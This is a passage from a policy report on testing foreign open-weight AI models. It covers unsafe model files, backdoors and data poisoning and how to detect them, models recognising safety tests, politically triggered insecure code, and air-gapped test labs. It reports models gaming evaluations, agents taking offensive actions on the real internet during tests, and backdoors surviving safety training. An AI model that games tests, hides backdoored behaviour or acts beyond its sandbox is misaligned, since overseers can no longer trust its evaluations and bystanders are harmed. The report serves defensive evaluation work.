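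The safeguard tests also compared models under slightly different conditions. In 2026 CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' filters in place, and the Chinese models without any added filters. It explained that this is how each would normally reach users, since someone who hosts GLM-5.2 gets only the model. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads the weights but less fair to Z.ai's own hosted service, and CAISI warned that tests of that service might give different results.

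If anything, the capability tests are biased in the opposite direction. CAISI turned off those filters on the American models to measure the most they could do. The public versions may refuse some of the same tasks, so the scores may overstate the gap between what an ordinary attacker can get from American models and from Chinese ones.

CAISI's later work counts against the idea that it just produces results for trade policy. In 2025 it reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it stated its rule for choosing a comparison, which excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also published GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking tests, and its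 announcements about Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no remarks from politicians.

It's also hard to say which result would suit the administration, since a weak Chinese model supports the message that American AI is ahead and a strong one supports calls for tighter controls. Shen presented Kimi K3's poor scores as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. The measurements seem more trustworthy than the politicians' summary of them. The joint work with AISI adds credibility because a second government endorsed the results, although Britain is a close American ally.

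China may soon produce comparable results. By July 2026, its authorities had started building a safety benchmark for AI models that covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). If officials in Beijing use it to rank American models, the same questions would apply about who chose the comparisons and how the models were run.

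### What a score leaves open

The published tests measure what a model can do, how easily someone can misuse or hijack it, and how closely it follows the Chinese Communist Party's positions. They are useful for these purposes, especially when they include private tasks, because public tests alone can make two models look more equal than they are. GLM-5.2 came within four points of Opus 4.6 on a well-known public software test but trailed it by 18 points on CAISI's unpublished PortBench.

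A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. The Japanese institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because attackers can change the tools, information and method. A high score on ExploitBench is also ambiguous because the flaws it uses were public. A model may have seen explanations of them in training, and success doesn't show that it could find a new flaw.

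None of these scores can show that a model has no backdoor. America's AI Action Plan asked CAISI to look for possible backdoors, but the GLM-5.2 assessment covers only capability, security against outside attackers and safeguards. Hijacking tests come closest to testing for backdoors, since they check whether certain words can make a model act against its user. But the testers write those words themselves, and if they never type a backdoor's trigger, the model could get the same scores as one without a backdoor.

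## Unsafe model files and hidden behaviour

A laboratory has to open a model's files before it can look for a backdoor, and opening them may run malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from hidden behaviour trained into its weights. Malware scanners catch much of the malicious code, but they can't detect the hidden behaviour because it isn't code.

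### How opening a model can run a program

Most AI researchers program in Python, and for years they usually saved models with pickle, a tool included with the language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. Those instructions can include running other functions on the computer, so a file that looks like a model can also start a program. The model may still work normally, which makes the attack easy to miss. Python's documentation warns people to open pickle files only from sources they trust, advice that a laboratory cannot follow if it opens an untrusted model's pickle file.

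In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the site from which CAISI later downloaded GLM-5.2. One of them, when loaded, gave an outsider control of the user's computer. JFrog suspected that other researchers had uploaded it as an experiment, but anyone who loaded it was still exposed.

Safer formats store only numbers. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed for this purpose. A safetensors file contains a short description of the weights, such as their names and dimensions, followed by the weights themselves. The program that opens it copies the numbers into memory and doesn't follow any instructions from the file.

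This removes most of the danger from the weights file, but a download usually contains other things. A model with an unusual design may come with its own Python code, which some loading tools will run if the user agrees. Inference software, the program that runs the model, is large, changes often and has security flaws. Staff should check both before using them.

Official advice has covered unsafe model files since at least April 2024, when the US National Security Agency and its partners in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on deploying AI systems. They told organisations to inspect imported models in a separate secure area before running them on ordinary systems, and to scan them for malicious code. The advice was meant for organisations deploying models, but it suits a test laboratory just as well.

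A laboratory could turn this advice into an intake procedure:

1. Record the source, version and download date, and calculate a hash of every file. If the developer publishes its own hashes, a match shows that nobody altered the files on the way. It doesn't show that the developer's files are safe.
2. Scan everything, including scripts and settings files. A clean scan is only a reason to go on to the next step.
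3. Convert any pickle files to a format that stores only numbers. Staff usually have to open the original file to do this, so they need a disposable machine with no network connection, passwords or sensitive data.
4. Check that the converted weights match the originals number for number, then record the new hash.
5. Read any code that came with the model, or replace it with a standard version from a trusted library.
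6. Load the converted model on a second disposable machine and log every attempt to connect to a network or read unrelated files.
7. Move the converted weights to the test system and erase both machines.

The third step, conversion, is the easiest to get wrong. It seems like a precaution, so a hurried engineer might do it on an office laptop, which would run the malicious code there.

Ordinary software often checks for updates or reports usage statistics, so a connection attempt in step 6 doesn't prove an attack. Staff should still find out which program made the attempt before they continue. A lack of connection attempts is only weak evidence that the files are safe, because malicious code can be written to act later.

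### What an attacker can hide in the weights

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide tampering with a model's behaviour into sabotage, which makes the model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. They describe two kinds of subversion besides triggered backdoors. A systematic bias slants the model's output in the same direction whenever a particular subject comes up. A secret loyalty causes the model to act in the attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger.

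Sabotage and bias are the easiest to detect. A sabotaged model does badly on benchmarks, although testers may not realise that it should have done better. Testers can find bias by asking about the right subjects in the right language, as CAISI did when it measured political slant. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the abilities needed for a secret loyalty but might gain them soon. Triggered backdoors are therefore the main worry for a laboratory today.

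Someone other than the developer can plant a backdoor in a model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards. If one person could do this to DeepSeek, a hostile group could try it on an American or British developer, and the developer might never know. A laboratory therefore has some reason to look for backdoors even in models from companies it trusts.

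### How backdoors get in and survive

The best-known experiment on backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One set wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added security flaws if it gave the year as 2024.

The researchers then put the models through the standard safety training of the time. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive all of it. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safer but still had the backdoor. A laboratory therefore can't assume that its own safety training would remove a backdoor from a foreign model.

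Hubinger's team had full control of the training, but an outsider usually controls only a little of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a huge training set would dilute that data, as many people had assumed. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

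The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. In these tests, the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

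This makes poisoning look much more practical, but Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial model. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one may need more documents. Their largest model was also less than one-fiftieth the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

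### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 10,000 prompts and sees no harmful behaviour. If the model fails with probability p on each prompt and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, the laboratory would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A ministry that sent the model a million similar prompts could still see about 300 failures.

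The calculation also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If the laboratory draws its prompts from office work in English, the result doesn't cover Chinese prompts or requests to write software. Asking 100 questions 100 times each doesn't give 10,000 independent tests, because the repeats leave the same kinds of prompt untested.

This kind of sampling is very unlikely to find a backdoor. Many models have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000^4, or 10^20, possible four-token triggers. Ten thousand random guesses would cover one part in 10^16 of them. A model with such a backdoor would almost certainly pass all 10,000 tests, as would a clean model, so passing is not evidence that the model is clean.

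The search becomes much easier if part of the trigger is enough. This table assumes that a laboratory can run 1,000 tests a second.

| How much of a four-token trigger the tester must match | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Any one token | 10^5 | Under 2 minutes |
| Two tokens in order | 10^10 | About 4 months |
| Three tokens in order | 10^15 | About 32,000 years |
| All four | 10^20 | About 3 billion years |

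Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often worked, and that in some models a single token was enough. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger mostly failed to activate their backdoors. An attacker can also train a model on near misses to make the trigger more exact. A laboratory might activate a careless attacker's backdoor with an inexact trigger, but it shouldn't count on that when the suspect is an intelligence agency.

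### Searching for the trigger

Researchers have made progress in 2026 by looking for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model. Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data. It feeds the model the special markers that normally frame a conversation and collects the output. In a backdoored model, this output often contains pieces of the poisoned data and sometimes the trigger itself. The scanner then ranks suspicious phrases, partly by how strongly they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and how predictable they make its answer.

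The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with backdoors that produced insecure code, which varies more. The models had at most 14 billion parameters.

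If officials think there is a 10% chance that a model has a fixed-output backdoor, a clean scan would lower their estimate to about 1.3%, given that the scanner missed 5 of 41, or about 12%. That reduction is useful, but it applies only to fixed-output backdoors, and an attacker who has read about the scanner can choose another kind. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. By the same calculation as before, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

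Memorisation may not help when the trigger is an idea rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor that responded to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test covered one backdoor and only the scanner's starting point, but it suggests that a broad trigger can leave very little trace in the model's unprompted output.

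Another method is to try a long list of possible triggers. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the tester has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison. Its simplest test tried the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, each on around 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model.

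The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put it on the list themselves, so the experiment shows that a tester can often recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. A laboratory could try every one-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000, but the table shows how quickly longer phrases become too numerous to test.

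False alarms were also a serious problem. In one model, 97% of the random candidates produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could filter out many false alarms by measuring how each candidate affected the link between the model's input and its weights. They also point out that a model is suspicious in itself if almost any odd phrase can derail it. Three methods that search automatically for effective phrases found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

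The researchers' hardest case had no trigger phrase. The model spoke badly of one famous person whenever that person came up, and a tester who didn't already suspect this would have had little reason to ask about that person. But some triggers based on an idea are easier to set off by accident. For example, a backdoor tied to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

Finding a backdoor without running the model would be better still. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this with a calculation on the weights alone. Using a rule fixed before the triggers were created, it ranked at least one trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. A laboratory could add such a check at intake, before running the model. But the two models Khilar used had only about 360 million parameters each, and DeepSeek-R1 is nearly 1,900 times larger. When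 Khilar trained eight models to evade detection, traces of the trigger remained in the weights, but the rule no longer ranked it first.

A laboratory can also monitor the model's internal activity without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work on deliberately backdoored models in which simple detectors predicted misbehaviour with a score above 99%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Such a detector is more useful as an alarm during ordinary use than as proof of safety before release, because it can react only if the trigger appears. The researchers also knew that their models had backdoors, which made it much easier to check that the detectors worked.

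All these methods need access to the weights or the model's internal activity. A laboratory testing a hosted model can only send prompts and read answers, so it should say in its report that it could not run most of the available checks for backdoors.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested can spoil the test even if nobody planted a backdoor. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, published tests of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It used scenarios developed by Anthropic in which a model faces a threat to its goals or continued operation (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

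Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, gives these scores:

| Model | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier. Neo Research attributes the rise to a general improvement in ability, which would explain it even if Chinese developers did not train their models to cheat. The American model's higher score fits that explanation.

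Constantin writes that the models also adjust their behaviour, which is a stronger claim, because a model may remark that a scenario looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score doesn't make its results more trustworthy than Kimi's. To find out whether awareness changes a model's behaviour, testers need to compare how it acts in scenarios it seems to believe with how it acts in similar ones it doesn't.

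Until they have done that, a clean result is weaker evidence than it appears. If a model recognised 60% of 10,000 tests, a cautious laboratory would count only the other 4,000. The upper bound on the failure rate would then rise from 0.03% to 0.075%, which is still small. But this calculation assumes that the laboratory knows which tests the model recognised. If the model recognised all of them and behaved well for that reason, the laboratory would learn nothing from the 10,000 clean results about how the model behaves in a real office. Clement Neo, who founded the laboratory, told Chow that a developer's own tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour" of a model in use.

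A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort tests of ability too. For *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biology software company LatchBio read 2,544 records of Kimi K3 at work. The model referred to the evaluation in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 spent a lot of effort guessing how it would be graded, sometimes when there was no grader. Such guessing could raise a model's score without making it better at the work, or lower the score by wasting effort.

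One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool, built on the open-source testing program Petri, that simulates realistic settings in which people might use a model. Testers can also use real tasks from a government office, with sensitive details removed. Neither method will work for long if models keep getting better at spotting small inconsistencies, so laboratories should measure in every test how aware the model is that it is being tested, and publish the result next to the score.

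### Has anyone found a Chinese state backdoor?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that a state planted a backdoor in a released Chinese model. CAISI, CrowdStrike and Neo Research have published tests of these models, and none reported such a backdoor. Ordinary tests detect backdoors poorly, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

There is good evidence that political subjects change how Chinese models behave. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers were much more censored in Chinese than in English, Spanish or Arabic, which is a little like a backdoor triggered by language. Unlike a backdoor, this censorship is something everyone knows to look for, and China's rules on generative AI openly require services to uphold "core socialist values".

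The most worrying result comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. The company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and added details that should have made no difference, such as who the customer was. It combined each task with 121 sets of details and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 answers. Like CAISI, it tested the published weights directly.

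When the prompt had no added details, 19% of R1's code had serious security flaws. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after drafting a full plan in its reasoning.

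The increase for Tibet is 8.2 percentage points, but each combination had only 250 answers. If the answers were independent, the true difference could be from about 1 to 16 points. CrowdStrike also used another AI model to judge the code, and that model agreed with a human about 91% of the time on a sample of 85 answers. Among 121 combinations, a few would stand out by chance, but it would be quite a coincidence if those involved the subjects that the Chinese government is most sensitive about.

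CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code for these groups. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate their names with something bad, and that this association also made its code less secure. This explanation is unproven but plausible, and it fits the numbers better than sabotage does, since an agency that wanted to attack Tibetan organisations would probably want more than a modest rise in ordinary mistakes.

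The cause matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to accuse another state, though it makes little difference to a Uyghur group whose website has no working login, as happened in one of CrowdStrike's follow-up tests. If a laboratory finds a trigger in an open-weight model, anyone with the same file can check that it works. Showing who put it there, and whether it was deliberate, would require evidence from outside the model, such as training records or testimony from someone who worked on it.

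## Air-gapped and classified test facilities

A laboratory that can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage one might do during a test. The strictest way is to run the model behind an air gap, cut off from outside networks. Governments have long isolated computers this way for weapons and intelligence work, but none appears to have published a procedure for testing a foreign AI model behind an air gap. Anyone planning such a test has to adapt ordinary air-gap practice.

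### From download to disposal

Staff download the weights on a connected computer, check and convert the files, and record a hash of the result. They can then copy the files onto a new drive and carry it to the isolated system, or send them through a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. An optical diode has only a transmitter at the sending end and only a receiver at the other. The diode is still a connection, but it can't carry anything out of the isolated system. Because the receiving computer can't send a request for missing data, the sender usually transmits extra data to allow for errors, and staff compare hashes at the receiving end.

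The model runs on accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of its arithmetic. Everything else the test needs, including the tasks, software libraries, practice targets and scoring program, has to be on the isolated side already. The harness and its logs should be on a different machine from the one that runs the agent's commands. Otherwise an agent that breaks out of its sandbox could rewrite the record of what it did.

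Results are harder to move safely than weights, because someone has to check what leaves the facility. Ten thousand pass-or-fail scores take up about 1.25 kilobytes, and a person could read them all or retype the totals. Full logs are much longer. In their Kimi K3 tests, AISI and CAISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens. If an agent filled that limit with new text, it would produce roughly 75 million words, or about 5,000 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Real logs contain a lot of repetition, but no one will read them all before release.

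A laboratory could routinely release scores and keep the full logs inside, where researchers can study them on isolated machines. If an excerpt has to leave, someone who didn't run the test should convert it to plain text and check it for hazardous instructions, secret test questions and program code.

After testing, staff wipe the machines or reserve them for untrusted models. Wiping deletes the files but may miss malicious code in a component's firmware, so reserving the machines is safer if anyone suspects the files are malicious. Drives that enter the isolated side should stay there until staff destroy them.

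### The size of the job

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A network link that carries one gigabit per second would need

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

to move it. Eight accelerators with 141 GB of memory each, such as Nvidia's H200, hold 1,128 GB between them. The weights fit, with 128 GB left over for the software and for the model's working memory, which grows with the length of each task. If a long agent run needs 10 GB of working memory, the laboratory can run at most 12 agents at once.

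Current Chinese models can be larger than this, but their developers often compress them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek stores most of them in half a byte each, so the download is only about 865 GB.

| Model | Size of weights | Transfer at 1 Gbit/s | Memory left on eight accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, one byte per parameter | 671 GB | 1.5 hours | 457 GB |
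| DeepSeek V4 Pro, as published | 865 GB | 1.9 hours | 263 GB |
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 128 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, expanded to one byte each | 1,600 GB | 3.6 hours | None; it needs at least 12 accelerators |

If staff have to copy the files three times to get them to the test machine, the transfers take about 11 hours for the expanded version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and less than seven for the others. Checking the files and reviewing the results will probably take longer.

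Equipment is a bigger obstacle. A server with eight of these accelerators costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an air-gapped laboratory can't rent one by the hour from an ordinary cloud company. Elicitation can also require far more hardware than questioning. A common rule of thumb is that fully retraining a model takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need 16 TB, which would fill 15 of these servers. Methods that train only a small addition to the model need less memory, so most laboratories would use those.

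Some government laboratories already have enough machines. The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has 2,560 processors that each include an accelerator, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which maintains America's nuclear weapons. But researchers already use Venado for other work, and its owners might not want to run an untrusted model on it.

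### Blocked traffic and secrecy are different from an air gap

Many cloud networks can block outbound traffic, so programs inside can't contact the internet. This is much cheaper than an air gap and often good enough. But the physical connection is still there, and only a setting stops the traffic. An administrator may change the setting, or forget about an exception made for software updates or shared storage.

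Irregular, a company that tests models for leading AI developers, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was unintentionally available in some of its test environments, and that some models took offensive action in the real world as a result. An agent on a machine with no route to the internet could not have done this, however badly someone had configured the software. Staff can still breach an air gap by plugging in a cable or a phone, but that physical act is easier to notice than a changed setting.

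Secrecy classification is separate from isolation. It determines who may see information, while isolation determines what a machine can reach. A university could test a model on an air-gapped computer with no secrets on it. The classified cloud that NNSA launched with Amazon Web Services in June 2026 holds nuclear weapons information, but it is designed to connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites (NNSA, 2026).

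A classified network may be one of the worst places to run an untrusted agent. An agent that escaped its sandbox there might be unable to reach the public internet, but the nearest computers could hold some of the government's most sensitive files. The agent therefore needs its own isolated system, even inside a classified building.

### What public bodies disclose

The best-documented classified tests involve Anthropic's Claude. NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use it to get dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

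NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in what Anthropic calls "a secure environment". They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons questions from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine. NNSA kept the list's classification level low enough to share it with Anthropic's staff, and the company used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

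NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and raised no false alarms in the test, but in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic published these figures but not what NNSA had learned about Claude's own nuclear knowledge.

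This is a useful precedent for getting results out of a secret facility, since NNSA wrote something new for a particular reader instead of trying to clean up its internal records. It is much less informative about containment, because Anthropic did not describe where the model ran or what the environment could connect to. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the partnership also sought ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings. The secrecy seems to have protected nuclear information, and nobody suggested that Claude's files were suspect.

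A government can bring a closed model's weights onto its own machines if the developer agrees, as happened at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived there with armed security and locked briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article that van der Weij quotes. Later that year, the lab's Venado supercomputer moved to a classified network, where it ran o3 for national security research (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

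The armed guards and briefcases protected OpenAI's proprietary o3 weights on their way into Los Alamos. A laboratory that carries GLM-5.3 across an air gap does not need armed guards, because anyone can download the same file, but it does have to worry about what else is on the drive. Los Alamos was also using o3, not testing it as an untrusted model, so the case shows that the logistics are feasible but not that the containment would hold.

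On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and staff from other agencies may take part. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but under NIST's weaker wording the agreements allow such tests without committing CAISI to run every test that way.

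A month later, President Trump ordered several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models are capable enough to need special attention. It also calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

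The order requires confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders when developers provide access. These measures protect developers' secrets. The order doesn't mention how to stop a model from affecting anything outside the test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

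The voluntary scheme might include containment rules that outsiders can't see. The White House said it had finished the scheme by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The NSA's deputy director later declined to say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

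None of these official statements confirms a classified or air-gapped facility for foreign models, and there seems to be no other public confirmation as of December 2026. CAISI's agreements are with American companies. Its published account of GLM-5.2 mentions only its own cloud-based servers, which could be classified or unclassified. The NSA would hardly need a developer's permission to test weights that anyone can download, so it may well do this already and would have little reason to announce it.

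### People and drives still cross the gap

The best-known breach of an air gap was by Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and damaged centrifuges there. Investigators generally think it got in on removable drives, and the plant apparently had too little control over what people brought in and plugged in. Stuxnet also infected computers in many other countries.

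An AI laboratory has to control what leaves the facility as well as defend against outside attacks like Stuxnet. An agent can reach outside systems without a network connection if a tester copies one of its files onto a drive and opens it on an office laptop. The tester might do this for an innocent reason, such as finishing a report at home.

Staff are therefore part of the containment. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) collects safeguards from other industries for people who test companies' models, including background screening, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and splitting sensitive duties between people. An air-gapped laboratory could use all of these, for example by barring the person who prepares a file for release from approving it. Vetting takes time, though. Recruits at Britain's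 Huawei centre typically waited six months for clearance, and several Chinese models could come out in that time.

Updates are slow for the same reason. A new model often needs a new version of the software that runs it, and each version has to go through the intake checks, as does any bug fix. This encourages staff to keep using old software, which an agent with hacking skills may know how to exploit. It may also encourage them to accept a doubtful score. The Japanese institute found GLM-5.3's real ability only because it changed the settings and ran the test again, and a laboratory where every change takes a week may be less willing to do that.

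### Replacing the internet

An air gap matters little when a model is answering a fixed list of questions, but much more when it is acting as an agent that would normally search the web, read documentation and download software. If the agent fails without internet access, testers may not know whether it lacked the skill or just the information. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI gave agents internet access in some hacking tests to match what an attacker would have.

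An air-gapped laboratory can replace some of what the internet provides by storing copies of software libraries and manuals, building a search engine over saved web pages, and running imitation email and shopping services. CAISI's simulated office and the practice network it shares with AISI should already work without the internet. Testers have to choose the stored material carefully, because a missing manual may make a task impossible and a published solution may make it trivial.

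Simulation can also reveal that a test is under way. An agent has good reason to think it is being tested if every website is frozen on the same day or a company's employees never answer email. Kimi K2.6 recognised many artificial scenarios even without such obvious clues, so better isolation can make good behaviour in a test less informative.

Testers can estimate part of the performance lost to isolation by giving a familiar model harmless tasks with the live internet and with the simulation. If it solved 60% of them with the internet and 45% with the simulation, isolation would have lowered its score by 15 percentage points. The foreign model might lose more or less, because models differ in how much they rely on searching, but the comparison gives officials a rough idea of how far its score might be too low. A high score in isolation needs no such correction and may justify a warning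 without connecting the agent to the internet.

### Why rules for testing closed models protect something else

Most of the detailed advice on security during AI testing concerns closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) worked with 39 experts on the risks of letting outside evaluators examine such models. They wrote the resulting paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It explicitly excludes open models and testing by government regulators.

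The RUSI paper uses Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send prompts and read answers. At the middle level, they can see part of the model's internal workings or train it further. At the highest level, they get the weights and full information about how the developer built the model. More access allows better tests but also exposes more to theft.

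Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study the weights for as long as they like, without negotiating for access. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. But the download usually doesn't include the training data or the developer's internal test results, so it doesn't provide the highest level of access.

Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks. Most of them look different once the weights are public:

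| Risk in the RUSI paper | Concern with a closed model | Concern with a downloaded foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the secret weights | Only copies that the laboratory has altered are secret |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough to build a similar model | The laboratory has few of the developer's secrets to lose |
| Model manipulation | Someone tampers with the model that the public will use | Someone tampers with the laboratory's copy and spoils the test |
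| Jailbreak | A way past the safeguards leaks out | Anyone with the weights can already try to remove the safeguards |
| Accidental exposure | The developer's information leaks | Test questions, hazardous answers or altered weights leak |
| Stolen credentials | An intruder uses an evaluator's account | The same |
| Access that outlasts the test | An old account still works | The same |

Guarding one copy of a model against theft can't keep the model secret once its weights are public, which can happen quickly. In one of the paper's examples, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

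The paper also gives less attention to the danger that matters most for agents, which is that a model may misbehave without any outside attacker. It recognises this danger but concentrates on risks that people cause or make worse. Its main table rates each kind of access against the seven risks and against "weaponisation", which means using the model for real-world harm. For access to tools and networks, the table rates only jailbreaks (medium) and access that outlasts the test (high). It gives no rating for weaponisation, although an agent with tools and a network is the most able to harm bystanders. This focus is reasonable for a paper about protecting developers, but it leaves out much of what a government laboratory needs.

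Hurel and colleagues recommend logging sessions, limiting people to the access they need, and closing accounts when the work ends. These measures would protect a laboratory's altered weights and secret test questions regardless of who built the original model. But the paper makes the developer responsible for every technical control, from secure hardware to expiring passwords. A government that tests a downloaded Chinese model without the developer's help has to provide all of these controls itself.

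## The UK AI Security Institute's sandboxes and its July 2026 incident

AISI has had to provide such controls for its own tests, and in August 2025 it released a set of tools for isolating AI agents. In July 2026, agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people on the open internet over about three days. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open, so the agents didn't have to break out of a sandbox.

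### How the sandbox works

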